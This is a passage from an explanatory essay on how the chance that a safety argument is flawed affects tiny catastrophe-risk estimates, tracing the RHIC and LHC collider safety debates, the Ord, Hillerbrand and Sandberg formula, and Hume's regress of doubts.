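# The chance that the argument is wrong: argument failure in estimates of catastrophic risk, from the Large Hadron Collider to AI

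## The collider safety debate and the doubt about its risk figures

Argument failure occurs when the reasoning behind a risk figure is unsound because its theory, model or calculation is inadequate. It could affect any expert estimate of the chance of a catastrophe, but it matters mainly when the estimate is tiny. If a long argument concludes that a risk is one in a billion, the chance that the argument contains a mistake may well be greater than that. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, set out the problem in general form in *Probing the Improbable*. The same doubt applies to current estimates of the chance of catastrophe from AI, but the question developed in a dispute over whether a particle collider could destroy the Earth.

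Conditional probability is central to the dispute. It is the chance of one thing assuming that another is true, and the probability of X given A is written P(X|A). For example, a traveller might have a one in a hundred chance of missing a morning flight if the alarm clock rings, and a much higher chance if it does not.

### Three ways a collider might end the world

A collider accelerates two beams of particles to nearly the speed of light and smashes them together, concentrating a lot of energy in a very small space. Each new machine reaches conditions that no laboratory has produced before. Critics have worried about three outcomes.

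One is vacuum decay. The vacuum of our universe may not be the lowest-energy state of empty space. If it isn't, a violent enough disturbance might tip a small region into a lower state, and that region would grow at the speed of light and destroy everything in its path.

Another concern is strange matter. Ordinary nuclei contain two kinds of quark, up and down. Strange matter would also contain strange quarks, and some theorists have speculated that it could be more stable than ordinary matter. A small lump of it, called a strangelet, would be harmless if it had a positive charge, because it would gather electrons and remain inert in whatever solid it landed in. A negatively charged strangelet would attract a nucleus, absorb it, become negative again and attract the next one. In the worst case, this would continue until the whole planet had become a ball about 100 metres in radius.

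The last is a stable microscopic black hole, which might settle inside the Earth and grow. Under Einstein's theory of gravity alone, the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) could not make a black hole, but it might under some theories in which extra dimensions of space make gravity much stronger at short range. Physicists expect any black hole that small to vanish almost at once through Hawking radiation, in which particles escape from the edge of the hole and carry its mass away. They broadly agree that this happens, but when the LHC was nearing completion, no experiment had been sensitive enough to find direct evidence of it.

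The standard reply to all three is that such collisions already happen in nature, and the Earth and the stars have survived them. Cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, constantly hit the Earth, the Moon and the stars, some with far more energy than any collider can supply. Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008), in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, calculated that cosmic rays energetic enough to match the LHC's collisions strike each square centimetre of the Earth about 5 × 10^-14 times per second. Over the Earth's whole surface and its 4.5 billion years, that comes to more than 3 × 10^22 hits. Each of the LHC's two main detectors was expected to record about 10^17 collisions over its working life. Cosmic rays have therefore produced the equivalent of the whole LHC programme roughly a hundred thousand times on the Earth, a billion times on the Sun, and 10^31 times across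 the visible universe.

The argument is good but less conclusive than it looks, as physicists discovered while using it to defend an earlier machine.

### The Brookhaven papers

In 1999 the Brookhaven National Laboratory was about to switch on the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which smashes gold nuclei together. A reader named Walter Wagner wrote to *Scientific American* about black holes at Brookhaven. The physicist Frank Wilczek replied in the July issue and brought up strangelets, comparing them to "ice-9", a fictional substance that freezes an ocean on contact. Wilczek thought a strangelet disaster "not plausible", but the comments set off a surge of media inquiries, according to *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016). Brookhaven's director commissioned a safety report from four physicists, including Wilczek.

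*Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?* (Dar, De Rújula and Heinz, 1999), by three theorists at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, starts with a weakness in the cosmic-ray argument. When a cosmic ray hits the Moon, whatever the collision creates keeps moving at close to the speed of light, and a strangelet moving that fast would almost certainly break up against the first nuclei it met. RHIC's beams meet head-on, so a strangelet made there could be nearly at rest and so might survive. The Moon's long life is therefore weaker evidence of RHIC's safety than one would hope.

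To fill this gap, they used rare, nearly head-on collisions between cosmic rays in space as a natural collider. Slow strangelets from such collisions would drift with the interstellar gas and end up inside newly forming stars. If RHIC has a probability p of making a dangerous strangelet in any one collision, a star like the Sun should have collected about 10^16 × p of them. A contaminated star would turn into strange matter and explode much like a supernova, and astronomers see no more than about five supernovae per galaxy per thousand years. That limits p to around 10^-19. RHIC would make about 2 × 10^10 collisions a year, which puts the risk below 2 in a billion per year. They called this "a safe and stringent upper bound" and added that it would be safe to run RHIC for 500 million years.

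The last claim is wrong on arithmetic alone, since a risk of 2 in a billion per year over 500 million years adds up to one expected catastrophe.

*Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, by Jaffe, Busza and colleagues on the Brookhaven panel, rested mainly on theory. A disaster would require that strange matter be stable in bulk, that very small lumps of it (strangelets) last long enough to matter, that its most stable form be negatively charged, and that a collision hot enough to melt nuclei could produce something so cold and fragile. The panel thought each of these unlikely. On one model, which the panel considered far too generous, a typical dangerous strangelet would appear once in 10^46 collisions. The panel also gave bounds based on the Moon's survival, but these depended heavily on the assumptions used. The table gives the panel's revised figures for RHIC's planned ten-year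 life.

| Lunar collisions assumed able to make a dangerous strangelet | Upper bound on the risk over ten years |
|---|---|
| Iron on iron, at the energies of an older Brookhaven accelerator | 2 in 100 billion |
| Heavy nuclei such as gold on iron, at those same lower energies | 2 in a million |
| Iron on iron, at RHIC's energies | 1 in 100,000 |
| Heavy nuclei such as gold on iron, at RHIC's energies | none |

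The last row most closely matches what RHIC would do, and in that case the Moon provides no bound. The panel considered the first row the reasonable one because they expected strangelets to form more readily at lower energies.

The two teams also damaged each other's arguments. Dar and colleagues' scenario of slow strangelets invalidated the lunar bounds. The Brookhaven panel pointed out that a strangelet lasting about a ten-millionth of a second would decay before reaching a star, but would have time to come to rest in matter near RHIC. In that case, they wrote, the bound from supernovae "evaporates". They regarded both loopholes as contrived, and they may well have been right. But the reassurance now depended on a judgement about which assumptions were implausible, rather than on evidence from the Moon or stars.

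### Adrian Kent and the comfortable margin

The first version of the Brookhaven paper had weaker bounds. For iron collisions at RHIC's energies, the bound was about 1 in 10,000, which the panel described as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". The Cambridge physicist Adrian Kent objected in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2003) that "no sane person would seek to reassure the public" with a bound like that on the chance of destroying the Earth.

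The panel then released a second version, in which a refined calculation improved the bound tenfold, to 1 in 100,000. This version replaced the talk of comfort with a statement that the panel did not attempt to decide what level of risk was acceptable. (The published version of Kent's paper gave the two bounds as 1 in 5,000 and 1 in 50,000. Kent had accidentally doubled them, and corrected the error in 2015 after a reader queried it.) Kent understood that the US government had authorised RHIC partly because of the first version, and noted that Brookhaven's website still linked to that version in April 2003.

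Kent offered a guess about why four eminent physicists called a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe comfortable. If RHIC were nearly certain to cause a catastrophe, cosmic rays should have made about 10,000 dangerous strangelets on the Moon, and the chance that the Moon would still exist would be about e^-10,000, which is effectively zero. The Moon's survival therefore feels like overwhelming evidence of safety, but it excludes only near-certain catastrophe. If the chance of catastrophe were instead 1 in 10,000, the expected number of dangerous strangelets on the Moon would be one. The Moon's chance of surviving would then be e^-1, or about 37%, so its existence is hardly evidence against a risk of that size.

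Kent's larger complaint was that nobody had asked how small a risk would be acceptable. Dar and colleagues' bound on the probability of catastrophe was 2 in 100 million over ten years. With six billion people then alive, that bound allows up to 120 expected deaths, and Kent doubted that anyone would have authorised RHIC if it were certain to kill 120 people. British rules on radioactive waste implied a far stricter limit. They tolerated a yearly risk of roughly one in a million of killing a handful of people, and scaling that up to the whole population gives a limit of about 10^-15 per year, before counting future generations.

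De Rújula called it "absurd" to multiply the bound by the world's population. A better reply is that these figures are upper bounds and the true risk could be zero, as Kent readily agreed. Another is that physics has benefits, which should be weighed against the risk. Some people involved in policy at the two laboratories favoured an "asteroid test", under which a man-made extinction risk is tolerable if it is smaller than the natural risk from asteroids, perhaps one in a billion per year. Kent was unpersuaded, because we don't let a factory kill 10,000 people a year on the grounds that far more people die anyway. The point about benefits seems to me the strongest, but it would show that the risk was worth running, whereas the public had heard that the risk was negligible.

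### The survivors' view

The case against vacuum decay had another gap, which went unnoticed for longer. It relied on a 1983 calculation by Piet Hut and Martin Rees, who counted the cosmic-ray collisions in the part of the universe whose effects could have reached us by now. There have been roughly 10^47 collisions comparable to RHIC's. None set off a vacuum decay, since we would not be here if one had.

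Earth's survival alone does not show that planet-destroying catastrophes are rare, because anyone who checks whether their planet has survived will find that it has, even in a universe where most planets do not last. Similarly, a survey of living skydivers will not find anyone whose main and reserve parachutes both failed, whatever the failure rate. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, called this an observation selection effect. Our survival is consistent with a typical region of space being sterilised every 10,000 years and Earth being an extraordinarily lucky exception.

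They proposed two repairs. For black holes and strange matter, one can look at objects whose destruction would have left us alive to notice it, such as other planets and very old stars. This doesn't work for vacuum decay, because the bubble travels at the speed of light and would destroy any observers before they could see it. For that case they used the date of the Earth's formation. If regions of space were often wiped out, nearly all observers would live on planets that formed early, before their region was destroyed. The Earth formed rather late, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. Combining that with a model of when habitable planets form, they concluded with 99.9% confidence that such catastrophes happen less than once per billion years. They then took from the Brookhaven paper the claim that these events happen naturally at least a thousand times more often than accelerators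 would cause them, and put the risk from accelerators below 1 in 10^12 per year.

Kent also objected to this, arguing in *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom* (2005) that the Earth's birth date is no evidence about catastrophes that can only strike a planet once it exists, which are most of those on the list. This objection has less force against the extended version of the paper, where Tegmark and Bostrom thank Kent for spotting loopholes and use the birth date specifically for vacuum decay, which would ruin a region of space whether or not it had planets yet. The other objection looks harder to answer. On the Brookhaven panel's more cautious assumptions, the factor of a thousand falls to ten, and nobody had shown that the chance of those assumptions being right was small compared with 1 in 10^12.

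Ord and colleagues emphasize that RHIC had run for five years on a flawed safety argument before anyone noticed the flaw. I would make a slightly narrower claim, because the selection effect undermines the vacuum decay argument but not that of Dar and colleagues, which relied on explosions in distant stars that we could have observed. Even so, experts had examined a safety argument with the whole world at stake and missed a flaw in it, and the attempt to fix it had problems of its own.

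### The Large Hadron Collider

With the LHC, black holes became the main concern in the debate. Johnson (2017), in *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*, traces how the official reasons for confidence kept changing. In 1999 physicists gave an assurance that no collider in the foreseeable future could make a black hole. In 2001 two teams of theorists showed that, under certain assumptions, the LHC could. A CERN group replied in 2003 that any such holes would evaporate. The next year a pioneer of the theory of black hole evaporation cast doubt on the theory. CERN commissioned new work that did not depend on evaporation, and this led to a long paper by Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano in 2008.

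One can read this history as science working properly, with each weakness prompting a better argument, or as a series of cases in which people were confident of the conclusion first and looked for arguments to support it afterwards. Johnson leans towards the second reading, and quotes John Ellis, a CERN theorist and the first-named author of the 2008 safety report, calling the safety reviews "a foregone conclusion".

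Four of the five physicists in Ellis's group worked in CERN's own theory division. The group addressed the problem of slow particles by arguing that a stable black hole with an electric charge would stop inside the Earth or the Sun even if a cosmic ray had made it. A neutral one would stop inside a white dwarf or a neutron star, and these dense stars have survived. The group found "no basis for any conceivable threat" but did not give a probability.

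Wagner, whose letter had helped to start the RHIC scare, sued with Luis Sancho in Hawaii to stop the LHC. Judge Helen Gillmor of the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii dismissed the case, *Sancho v. U.S. Department of Energy et al* (2008), in September 2008, ruling that the federal courts lacked jurisdiction. The Ninth Circuit rejected the appeal in *Luis Sancho, et al v. US Department of Energy, et al* (2010). It held that a speculative fear of future harm does not give a person the right to sue, and that the US government did not control CERN in any case. It added that the alleged injury, "destruction of the earth", was in no way attributable to a missing environmental impact statement. Neither ruling settled whether the LHC was safe. When Johnson (2009) reviewed the litigation in *The Black Hole Case*, no court had ruled on the merits, and none looked likely to.

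Ord and colleagues asked what probability of catastrophe a reader should assign when a report concludes that it is one in a billion. Answering this did not require taking sides on the physics. The reported figure is the probability of catastrophe if the argument is sound, but the reader wants the overall probability, which must also account for cases where the argument fails. Similarly, if a report concludes that catastrophe is impossible, that conclusion depends on its reasoning being sound.

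Kent had made a similar point some years earlier. In everyday research, a hypothesis with a 1% chance of being right is often not worth pursuing, but according to Kent's *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* (2000), even a one in a million probability of error is "alarmingly high" when the aim is to rule out global catastrophe. Ord and colleagues added a formula connecting the chance of error to the chance of disaster. They claimed that the 2008 report should not settle whether the LHC was safe, but did not claim that the LHC was dangerous.

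### What the uneventful run shows

The LHC started up on 10 September 2008. Soon afterwards, a faulty electrical connection damaged 53 of its magnet units and spilled six tons of helium into the tunnel, which delayed the experiments. Its first run reached 8 trillion electronvolts, a little over half the design energy, and a refit later raised this to 13 trillion. The collider found the Higgs boson, the particle it was best known for seeking, and its collisions caused no catastrophe. CERN shut it down in June 2026 after nearly 18 years, and a more intense version is due in 2030 (Boyle 2026, *World's Most Powerful Collider Shuts Down for a Smashing Upgrade*).

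The LHC's uneventful record is some evidence against critics who thought disaster likely, but almost none against those who put the risk at one in a million. Even the evidence against the first group is subject to Tegmark and Bostrom's point, since nobody could have been around to report a disaster. An uneventful outcome had a 99.9999% chance if the risk over the whole run was one in a million, and a 99.9999999% chance if it was one in a billion. Someone who started out thinking these two risk figures equally likely should now give the first a probability of 49.999975%. It would take about three million such runs, all uneventful, to reject the one in a million figure with 95% confidence.

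We also can't judge from the outcome whether such a risk would have been acceptable, just as a driver who runs a red light at night and meets nobody hasn't shown that it was sensible. A one in a million chance of killing the 6.5 billion people alive in 2008 amounts to 6,500 expected deaths. Whether finding the Higgs boson would have justified that risk depends on what people knew and valued before the beams were switched on.

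A collider's measurements can be better evidence about safety than the planet's survival is. By 2008 RHIC had spent years recording which particles come out of heavy-ion collisions and in what proportions. The results fitted a simple thermal model, which predicts that the LHC would make strangelets even more rarely than RHIC, if they exist at all. Ellis and colleagues used those data in their safety case for the LHC. The data are evidence about how the feared disaster would happen, but Brookhaven could collect them only by running RHIC.

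## The formula and the lower bound it gives

The traveller with the alarm clock can illustrate the standard rule of probability for getting from a reported figure to an overall probability. Suppose the alarm rings on 95% of mornings, and the traveller misses the flight 1% of the time when it rings and 60% of the time when it doesn't. The chance of missing the flight is 0.95 × 0.01 plus 0.05 × 0.6, or just under 4%. The 1% figure is correct, but it covers only the mornings when the alarm rings, and about three quarters of the missed flights happen on mornings when it doesn't.

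Ord and colleagues treat an expert's risk estimate in the same way. X stands for the catastrophe, A for the case in which the argument is sound, and ¬A for argument failure. The reasoning has four steps.

1. The experts have calculated P(X|A), the probability of catastrophe if their argument is sound. They can allow for a mistake in one part of it, for instance by offering a second route to the same conclusion. They can't fully allow for the failure of the whole argument, because that would take a further argument about the first one.
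2. Experts make mistakes, so P(¬A) is greater than zero.
3. The argument is either sound or unsound, and never both. The probability of catastrophe is therefore the probability of "X and A" plus the probability of "X and ¬A".
4. By the definition of conditional probability, the probability of "X and A" is P(X|A) × P(A), and likewise for ¬A.

Putting these together gives

P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|¬A)P(¬A)

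On the left is the overall probability. On the right, P(X|A) is the reported figure, P(¬A) is the argument-failure probability, and P(X|¬A) is the fallback probability, meaning the chance of catastrophe if the argument turns out to be unsound. Neither of the two products can be negative, so dropping the first one leaves a lower bound:

P(X) ≥ P(X|¬A)P(¬A)

If the experts call the catastrophe impossible, the reported figure is zero and the bound becomes exact.

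The formula follows from ordinary probability theory, but people can still disagree about the three numbers that go into it. The experts' report gives only one of them.

### From one in a billion to one in a million

Suppose a report puts the risk of some catastrophe at one in a billion. The argument looks very solid, and a reader gives it a one in a thousand chance of being flawed. The reader also thinks the catastrophe highly unlikely even if the argument is flawed, and sets the fallback probability at one in a thousand as well. The overall probability is then

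(10^-9 × 0.999) + (10^-3 × 10^-3) ≈ 1.001 × 10^-6

which is just over one in a million, or a thousand times the reported figure. Almost none of this comes from the experts' calculation. If the catastrophe did happen, there would be a 99.9% chance that the argument had been unsound, and only a 0.1% chance that the argument was fine and the world had been extraordinarily unlucky.

Ord and colleagues present both of the reader's inputs as suppositions, but they suggest that one in a thousand is an optimistic failure rate for scientific arguments. Whether they are right depends on the historical record of errors.

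The same two inputs have very different effects on other reported figures.

| Reported figure | Overall probability | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a billion | 1 in a million | about 1,000 times higher |
| 1 in a million | 2 in a million | doubled |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1.1 in 100,000 | a tenth higher |
| 10% | 9.99% | slightly lower |

P(A) is usually close to 1, so the experts' own term, P(X|A)P(A), is about equal to the figure they report, P(X|A). The failure term, P(X|¬A)P(¬A), is the fallback probability times the failure probability, and it outweighs the experts' term when it is larger than that figure. With these inputs, this happens when the reported figure is below about one in a million.

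A flaw in the argument can be more likely than the reported catastrophe and still have little effect on the estimate. In the third row, a flaw is a hundred times as likely, but the estimate hardly changes because most flaws wouldn't lead to disaster.

Ord and colleagues write that an error term of 0.001% might make the difference between 0.001% and 0.002%, or between 10% and 10.001%. This simply adds the error term to the experts' estimate, whereas the full formula also reduces the experts' term in proportion to the chance that they are wrong. A fallback below 10% therefore lowers a 10% estimate slightly. The discrepancy is trivial here, but it matters for estimates much higher than 10%.

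The adjustment is also tiny in absolute terms, so it matters only when the stakes are enormous. An extra one in a million chance of a house fire doesn't justify a new analysis, but the same chance of a billion deaths amounts to 1,000 expected deaths.

### The popular version

People often shorten this to the claim that a risk can be no lower than the chance that the argument for its safety is wrong. This claim leaves out the fallback probability. In the example above, it would put the risk at one in a thousand at least, while the formula gives one in a million.

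The security writer Bruce Schneier posted the paper's abstract in *Evaluating Risks of Low-Probability High-Cost Events* (2009), and a reader warned against this mistake. Suppose one paper in 10,000 is wrong, and you publish a paper arguing that no pink unicorn will ever impale you. A flaw in the paper would mean only that you had failed to prove your safety. There would still be no unicorns, so your chance of being impaled is not 0.01%.

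The bound equals P(¬A) only if catastrophe is certain once the argument fails. The fallback probability can't exceed 1, so P(¬A) is the most that argument failure could contribute to the risk. The popular version incorrectly gives this maximum as a minimum. Someone with no view about the fallback probability gets no useful lower bound from the formula, because the product could be anything from zero to P(¬A).

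Another of Schneier's readers pointed out that the unicorn comparison works only if the reasonable alternatives to the flawed theory also make the event extremely unlikely. Somebody has to examine the alternatives to know that, which takes no effort for unicorns but a good deal of physics for stable black holes.

Nick Bostrom, who had helped to find the survivorship gap in the case against vacuum decay, restated the argument in *Global Policy* in 2013 and kept both factors. He wrote that a crucial flaw in a scientific analysis may easily be more probable than the catastrophe the analysis treats as negligible, and that the probability of catastrophe given such a flaw (the fallback) may be fairly high. Most of the risk would then lie in the uncertainty of the analysis. The formula does not support the claim that the fallback may be fairly high, because it holds equally well with a fallback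 of one in a trillion.

### How low the unknown numbers would have to be

For the LHC, Ord and colleagues asked how small the unknown numbers would have to be for the risk to be acceptable.

They counted the destruction of the Earth as at least as bad as 6.5 billion deaths, leaving aside the loss of all future generations. A probability p of that outcome is then at least as bad as 6.5 billion × p certain deaths. People who go by expected losses accept this, and so do people who are averse to risk, since they would consider the gamble worse still. If L is the largest number of expected deaths that would be acceptable, 6.5 × 10^9 × P(X) must be no more than L. The overall probability is at least as large as the failure term, so

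P(X|¬A)P(¬A) ≤ L / (6.5 × 10^9)

Suppose the limit is 1,000 expected deaths. The product on the left then has to be below about 1.5 × 10^-7. Suppose also that only one in 10,000 arguments that seem as good as the safety argument would contain a serious error. Dividing by 10^-4 gives a fallback probability of at most 0.0015. Running the collider would therefore be acceptable only if one would still put the chance of disaster below about one in 650 after learning that the safety argument was flawed.

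Only one of these inputs, the 6.5 billion, is a real count. Ord and colleagues picked the limit of 1,000 deaths to make the example easy to follow. They said it would be "very bold" to go much below a failure probability of one in a thousand, but granted one in 10,000 for the sake of argument. The maximum fallback is proportional to the limit on deaths and inversely proportional to the failure probability. With a failure probability of one in a thousand, the fallback would have to be below 0.015%. Adrian Kent's much stricter limit of about 10^-15 per year, with a failure probability of one in 10,000, would require a yearly fallback below one in 100 billion.

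Ord and colleagues thought it "overly bold" to put the fallback below 0.15% without a substantive argument. They accepted that somebody might provide one, or that independent checks might greatly reduce the chance of a flaw. Their position places the burden of proof on the people who want to run the machine, which is reasonable when everyone else shares the risk. But that is a judgement and doesn't follow from the inequality. Nobody had shown that the fallback was above 0.15% either. The inequality also leaves out the experts' own term, which has to be small too, so satisfying it wouldn't be enough to make the collider acceptable.

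Some of Schneier's readers criticised the method. One compared it to the Drake equation, which multiplies a string of guesses to estimate the number of civilisations in the galaxy, and called its answers "utterly uninformative". Another used the method's arithmetic to warn of a large expected death toll from dropping a pencil. This second objection is about how to choose the fallback probability.

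The Drake comparison is fair to the worked example but less fair to the inequality, which can be used without knowing the fallback probability. Given the limit and the failure rate, the inequality sets a threshold that the fallback probability must not exceed. A defender of the collider who accepts both figures but puts the fallback probability at 1% can see that this is too high to meet the limit.

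### Doubt about very high estimates

One might object that doubt about an argument makes its conclusion less certain without making it too low. If the experts have made a mistake, the true risk could as easily be smaller than they thought. Since P(A) is 1 − P(¬A), the formula can also take this form:

P(X) = P(X|A) + P(¬A) × [P(X|¬A) − P(X|A)]

The overall probability lies between the reported figure and the fallback, and it is closer to the fallback the more likely the argument is to fail. Doubt therefore raises the estimate if the fallback is higher than the reported figure and lowers it if it is lower. Ord and colleagues accept that the objection would succeed for an arbitrary estimate, but it fails for an estimate of one in a billion because almost any plausible fallback is higher.

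The same reasoning lowers very high estimates. A safety argument is an argument that a catastrophe is very unlikely, and a danger argument is an argument that one is fairly likely. Suppose a danger argument puts the chance of catastrophe at 99% but has a one in five chance of being unsound, and the chance of catastrophe if it is unsound is 10%. The overall probability is then 0.8 × 0.99 + 0.2 × 0.1, or about 81%.

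The formula also gives a lower bound on the chance of escaping catastrophe when an argument says the danger is high. That chance is at least the chance of escaping if the argument fails, multiplied by the chance that the argument fails. Here that is 0.9 × 0.2, or 18%, even if the argument puts catastrophe close to certain. There is no general rule for estimates in the middle, and doubt about a figure of 30% could raise or lower it.

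In *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2010) gives an example in which the estimated probability is very high. Suppose the election forecasting site FiveThirtyEight builds a model that gives the incumbent a 999,999,999 in a billion chance of winning, and you know nothing else about the race. Alexander would be much less confident of a win than that, because more than one time in a billion, a political scientist gets completely confused, a programmer writes a bug that ruins the results, or a staff member publishes them with the candidates swapped. The model's figure is the confidence inside the argument, and the overall probability is the confidence outside it.

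If there is a 1% chance that the model is worthless, and the incumbent would then have a 50% chance of winning, the incumbent's overall chance drops to 99.5%. The incumbent is still a strong favourite, but the challenger's chance has risen from one in a billion to one in 200.

Why should the fallback be 50%, when a bug could just as well have hidden an even stronger lead? Alexander's answer is that 50% is where someone who knows nothing about the race would start, and it takes good evidence to move far from there. A flaw weakens the evidence and so takes you back towards the starting point. If a person suffering from hallucinations announced that an angel had given the incumbent those same odds, nobody would adopt the figure on the grounds that it was equally likely to be too high or too low. (Alexander notes that incumbents in Congress actually win about 90% of the time. With that as the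 fallback, the challenger's chance would be one in a thousand.)

Lotteries are an exception. If Bob enters a lottery with a billion players, his chance of winning is one in a billion, and doubts about how the lottery works barely change that. Somebody may have fixed it, but there is no more reason to think they fixed it for Bob than for anyone else. In the formula, the fallback probability equals the reported figure, so allowing for a failed argument leaves the estimate unchanged. A tiny probability is therefore suspicious when it depends on an argument that moves it far from what one would otherwise estimate, not merely because it is tiny.

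Alexander also applied the distinction to the LHC. In an online discussion, one person had used the cosmic-ray argument to put the risk at one in 10^25. Someone who is only 99% sure that the argument is sound can use it to lower their estimate by a factor of 100 at most, for example from one in a million to one in 100 million. This limit assumes that they would return to their original estimate if the argument failed. Discovering a flaw could also make them more worried than they were at the start, and the reduction would then be less than a factor of 100.

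The most extreme case in the essay is a creationist calculation of the odds of a living cell's 60,000 proteins coming together by chance. It gave one in 10 to the power of 4,478,296, and its author took this as the odds in favour of a creator. Alexander called the result "possibly the most wrong anyone has ever been". He thought the arithmetic was probably right, but the calculation had no term for the possibility that life began in some way other than the one it modelled.

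### Applying the argument to itself

Ord and colleagues' reasoning is itself an argument and could be flawed. They agreed, and worked out how much difference this would make. Suppose, very pessimistically, that there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and that readers should take reported figures at face value. In the earlier example there is then a 90% chance that one in a billion is the right figure to use and a 10% chance that one in a million is:

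(0.9 × 10^-9) + (0.1 × 10^-6) ≈ 10^-7

The estimate falls from one in a million to one in ten million, which is still a hundred times the reported figure. In a weighted average of two probabilities of very different sizes, the larger one mostly determines the result unless it has almost no weight. A reader would have to be about 99.9% sure that the method was mistaken for the correction to be as small as the original figure.

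This answers a reader who suspects that the whole approach is misguided. It is more likely that the approach is sound but the inputs are bad, since the formula is a theorem and the one-in-a-thousand figures are guesses. The same calculation partly applies to doubts about the inputs. Someone who thinks the fallback is probably negligible, but gives a 10% chance to its being one in a thousand, should use the average of about one in 10,000, which again makes the overall risk about one in ten million. But someone who is confident that the fallback is below one in a million has no reason to revise the reported figure by more than a factor of two, even if they have doubts about the method.

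### Doubts about doubts

Estimating P(¬A), the probability that an argument fails, requires a further argument, which might also fail. Any estimate of how reliable that further argument is would be fallible too. If each new doubt weakens the estimate before it, it isn't obvious that any probability remains justified.

David Hume gave the classic version of this worry in *Of scepticism with regard to reason*, a section of *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739). He began with arithmetic. Its rules are certain, but people make mistakes in applying them, so merchants rely on the layout of their accounts as well as the skill of their bookkeepers. Every judgement therefore needs a second one, about how often our reasoning has misled us. That second judgement is also uncertain and needs a third, and so on forever. Each step takes something away, until "there remain nothing of the original probability".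 Hume could find no error in this reasoning, but he didn't think anyone could live by it. He thought that we can no more stop judging than stop breathing, and that after a step or two the reflections become so strained that they stop affecting what we believe.

On the usual reading, Hume's argument multiplies the probabilities of the successive judgements together, and a product of numbers below one usually shrinks towards zero. The philosophers Atkinson and Peijnenburg (2018), in *Till at last there remain nothing*, point out that this ignores the possibility that a belief is true even though the judgement supporting it is false. The correct rule has a second term to cover that case, and Ord and colleagues use the same rule.

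In their example, a mathematician called Maurice adds up the first thousand whole numbers by hand and gets 500,500. Suppose the answer has a 90% chance of being right if Maurice's assessment of his own reliability is true, and a 50% chance if it is false, because two slips might cancel out. Suppose the same percentages link each assessment to the next one up. With one layer of doubt, his confidence in the answer is 90%. With two it is 0.9 × 0.9 plus 0.5 × 0.1, or 86%. A third layer lowers it to 84.4% and a tenth to 83.3%, and an infinite number would leave it at exactly five sixths. Simply multiplying by 0.9 for each layer would give 35% after ten. With other numbers, confidence can rise as layers are added. In one of Atkinson and Peijnenburg's cases it climbs from 55% towards 60%.

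On this account, the popular version of the lower bound rests on the same mistake as Hume's. To say that the risk is at least P(¬A) is to assume that the world has no chance of being safe if the safety argument fails. This omits the second term from the probability of safety, just as Hume omitted it from the probability of a correct sum.

Doubts about a claim also matter less the further back in the chain of support they lie. William Roche, reviewing Atkinson and Peijnenburg's book *Fading Foundations* (2017), describes a chain in which each claim has a 99% chance of being true if the next one is true and a 4% chance if it is false. In a chain of three claims, cutting the probability of the last from 90% to 10% lowers the probability of the first from 89% to 17%. In a chain of a hundred, the same cut lowers it only from 80.1% to 79.6%.

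So endless layers of doubt do not generally reduce a probability to zero, but the early layers can still change it a lot, especially when the risk is tiny. Suppose the reader who gave the argument a one in a thousand chance of being flawed now admits a 10% chance that the true failure rate for such arguments is one in ten. This one added layer of doubt raises the averaged failure probability to about 1.1%, and the overall risk from one in a million to about 11 in a million.

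Peter Millican, in *Hume's Pivotal Argument, and His Supposed Obligation of Reason*, argues that reason does not oblige the reader to go on to a third layer, or a fourth. He imagines that you have to solve a quadratic equation with $1,000 at stake. You have got such equations right 95% of the time in the past, so it would be worth paying up to $50 to insure against a mistake. Reflecting on your own reliability is useful here, because you have a record to consult and a decision that depends on it. To go up another level, you would need information about how accurate your past assessments of your reliability had been, which few people have. That information might change what you would pay for the insurance, but it would be unlikely to change your answer to the equation.

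Millican also revives an objection by Hume's contemporary Thomas Reid that checking can increase confidence as well as reduce it. If you check your records and find that you were right 97% of the time, you should be more sure of your answer than before, even though the check itself was fallible.

Hume's conclusion is also hard to apply to risk estimates. As Millican reads the *Treatise*, a probability of nothing means having no belief either way, which on the modern scale is 50% rather than zero. A reader who followed the regress to its end would have to accept a 50% chance that running a collider destroys the Earth, and the same chance that switching it off does.

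For a collider report, records such as retracted papers and errors found years later give some evidence of how often scientific arguments fail. Those records are patchy, and a reader who is unsure whether the failure rate is one in a thousand or one in ten should average over the two when setting P(¬A). Much less is known about how well people make that kind of estimate, and on Millican's view they need not keep adding layers once they have no more information to use.

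## How often expert arguments turn out to be flawed

An argument about a risk can fail in its theory, its model or its calculations, and Ord and colleagues recommend estimating the chance of each kind of failure separately. Suppose astronomers want to know whether an asteroid will hit the Earth. Their theory is a general account of gravity, either Newton's or Einstein's. Their model applies the theory to this asteroid, using figures for its position, speed and mass. It leaves some things out, perhaps the pull of the smaller planets. Their calculation uses the model to work out the probability of an impact.

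A theory or model only has to be adequate, which means that it predicts the features that matter as precisely as the question requires, even if it isn't exactly true. Newton's mechanics is adequate for most purposes but not for electrons in an atom. A climate model might be adequate for predicting the global average temperature but not rainfall in one region.

If T means that the theory is adequate, M that the model is adequate and C that the calculations are correct, then

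P(A) = P(T) × P(M|T) × P(C)

P(M|T) is conditional because a model built on a bad theory is less likely to be adequate. P(C) has no condition because Ord and colleagues assume that people are equally likely to calculate correctly whether or not the model is adequate. That assumption is roughly true, although people probably check a calculation less carefully when they like the answer.

Suppose the theory has a 99.9% chance of being adequate, the model has a 99% chance of being adequate, and the calculations have a 97% chance of being correct. P(A) is then about 95.9%, so the argument has about a 4.1% chance of failing. When the separate chances of failure are this small, the total is very nearly their sum (0.1% + 1% + 3%), so the weakest part of the argument largely determines it.

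Risk analysts more often distinguish parameter uncertainty, about which numbers to put into a model, from model uncertainty, about which model to use. They can deal with these by trying a range of numbers and several models. But this doesn't allow for a mistake in the arithmetic, and comparing models won't reveal a mistaken theory that they all rely on.

### Kelvin, Castle Bravo and a lost spacecraft

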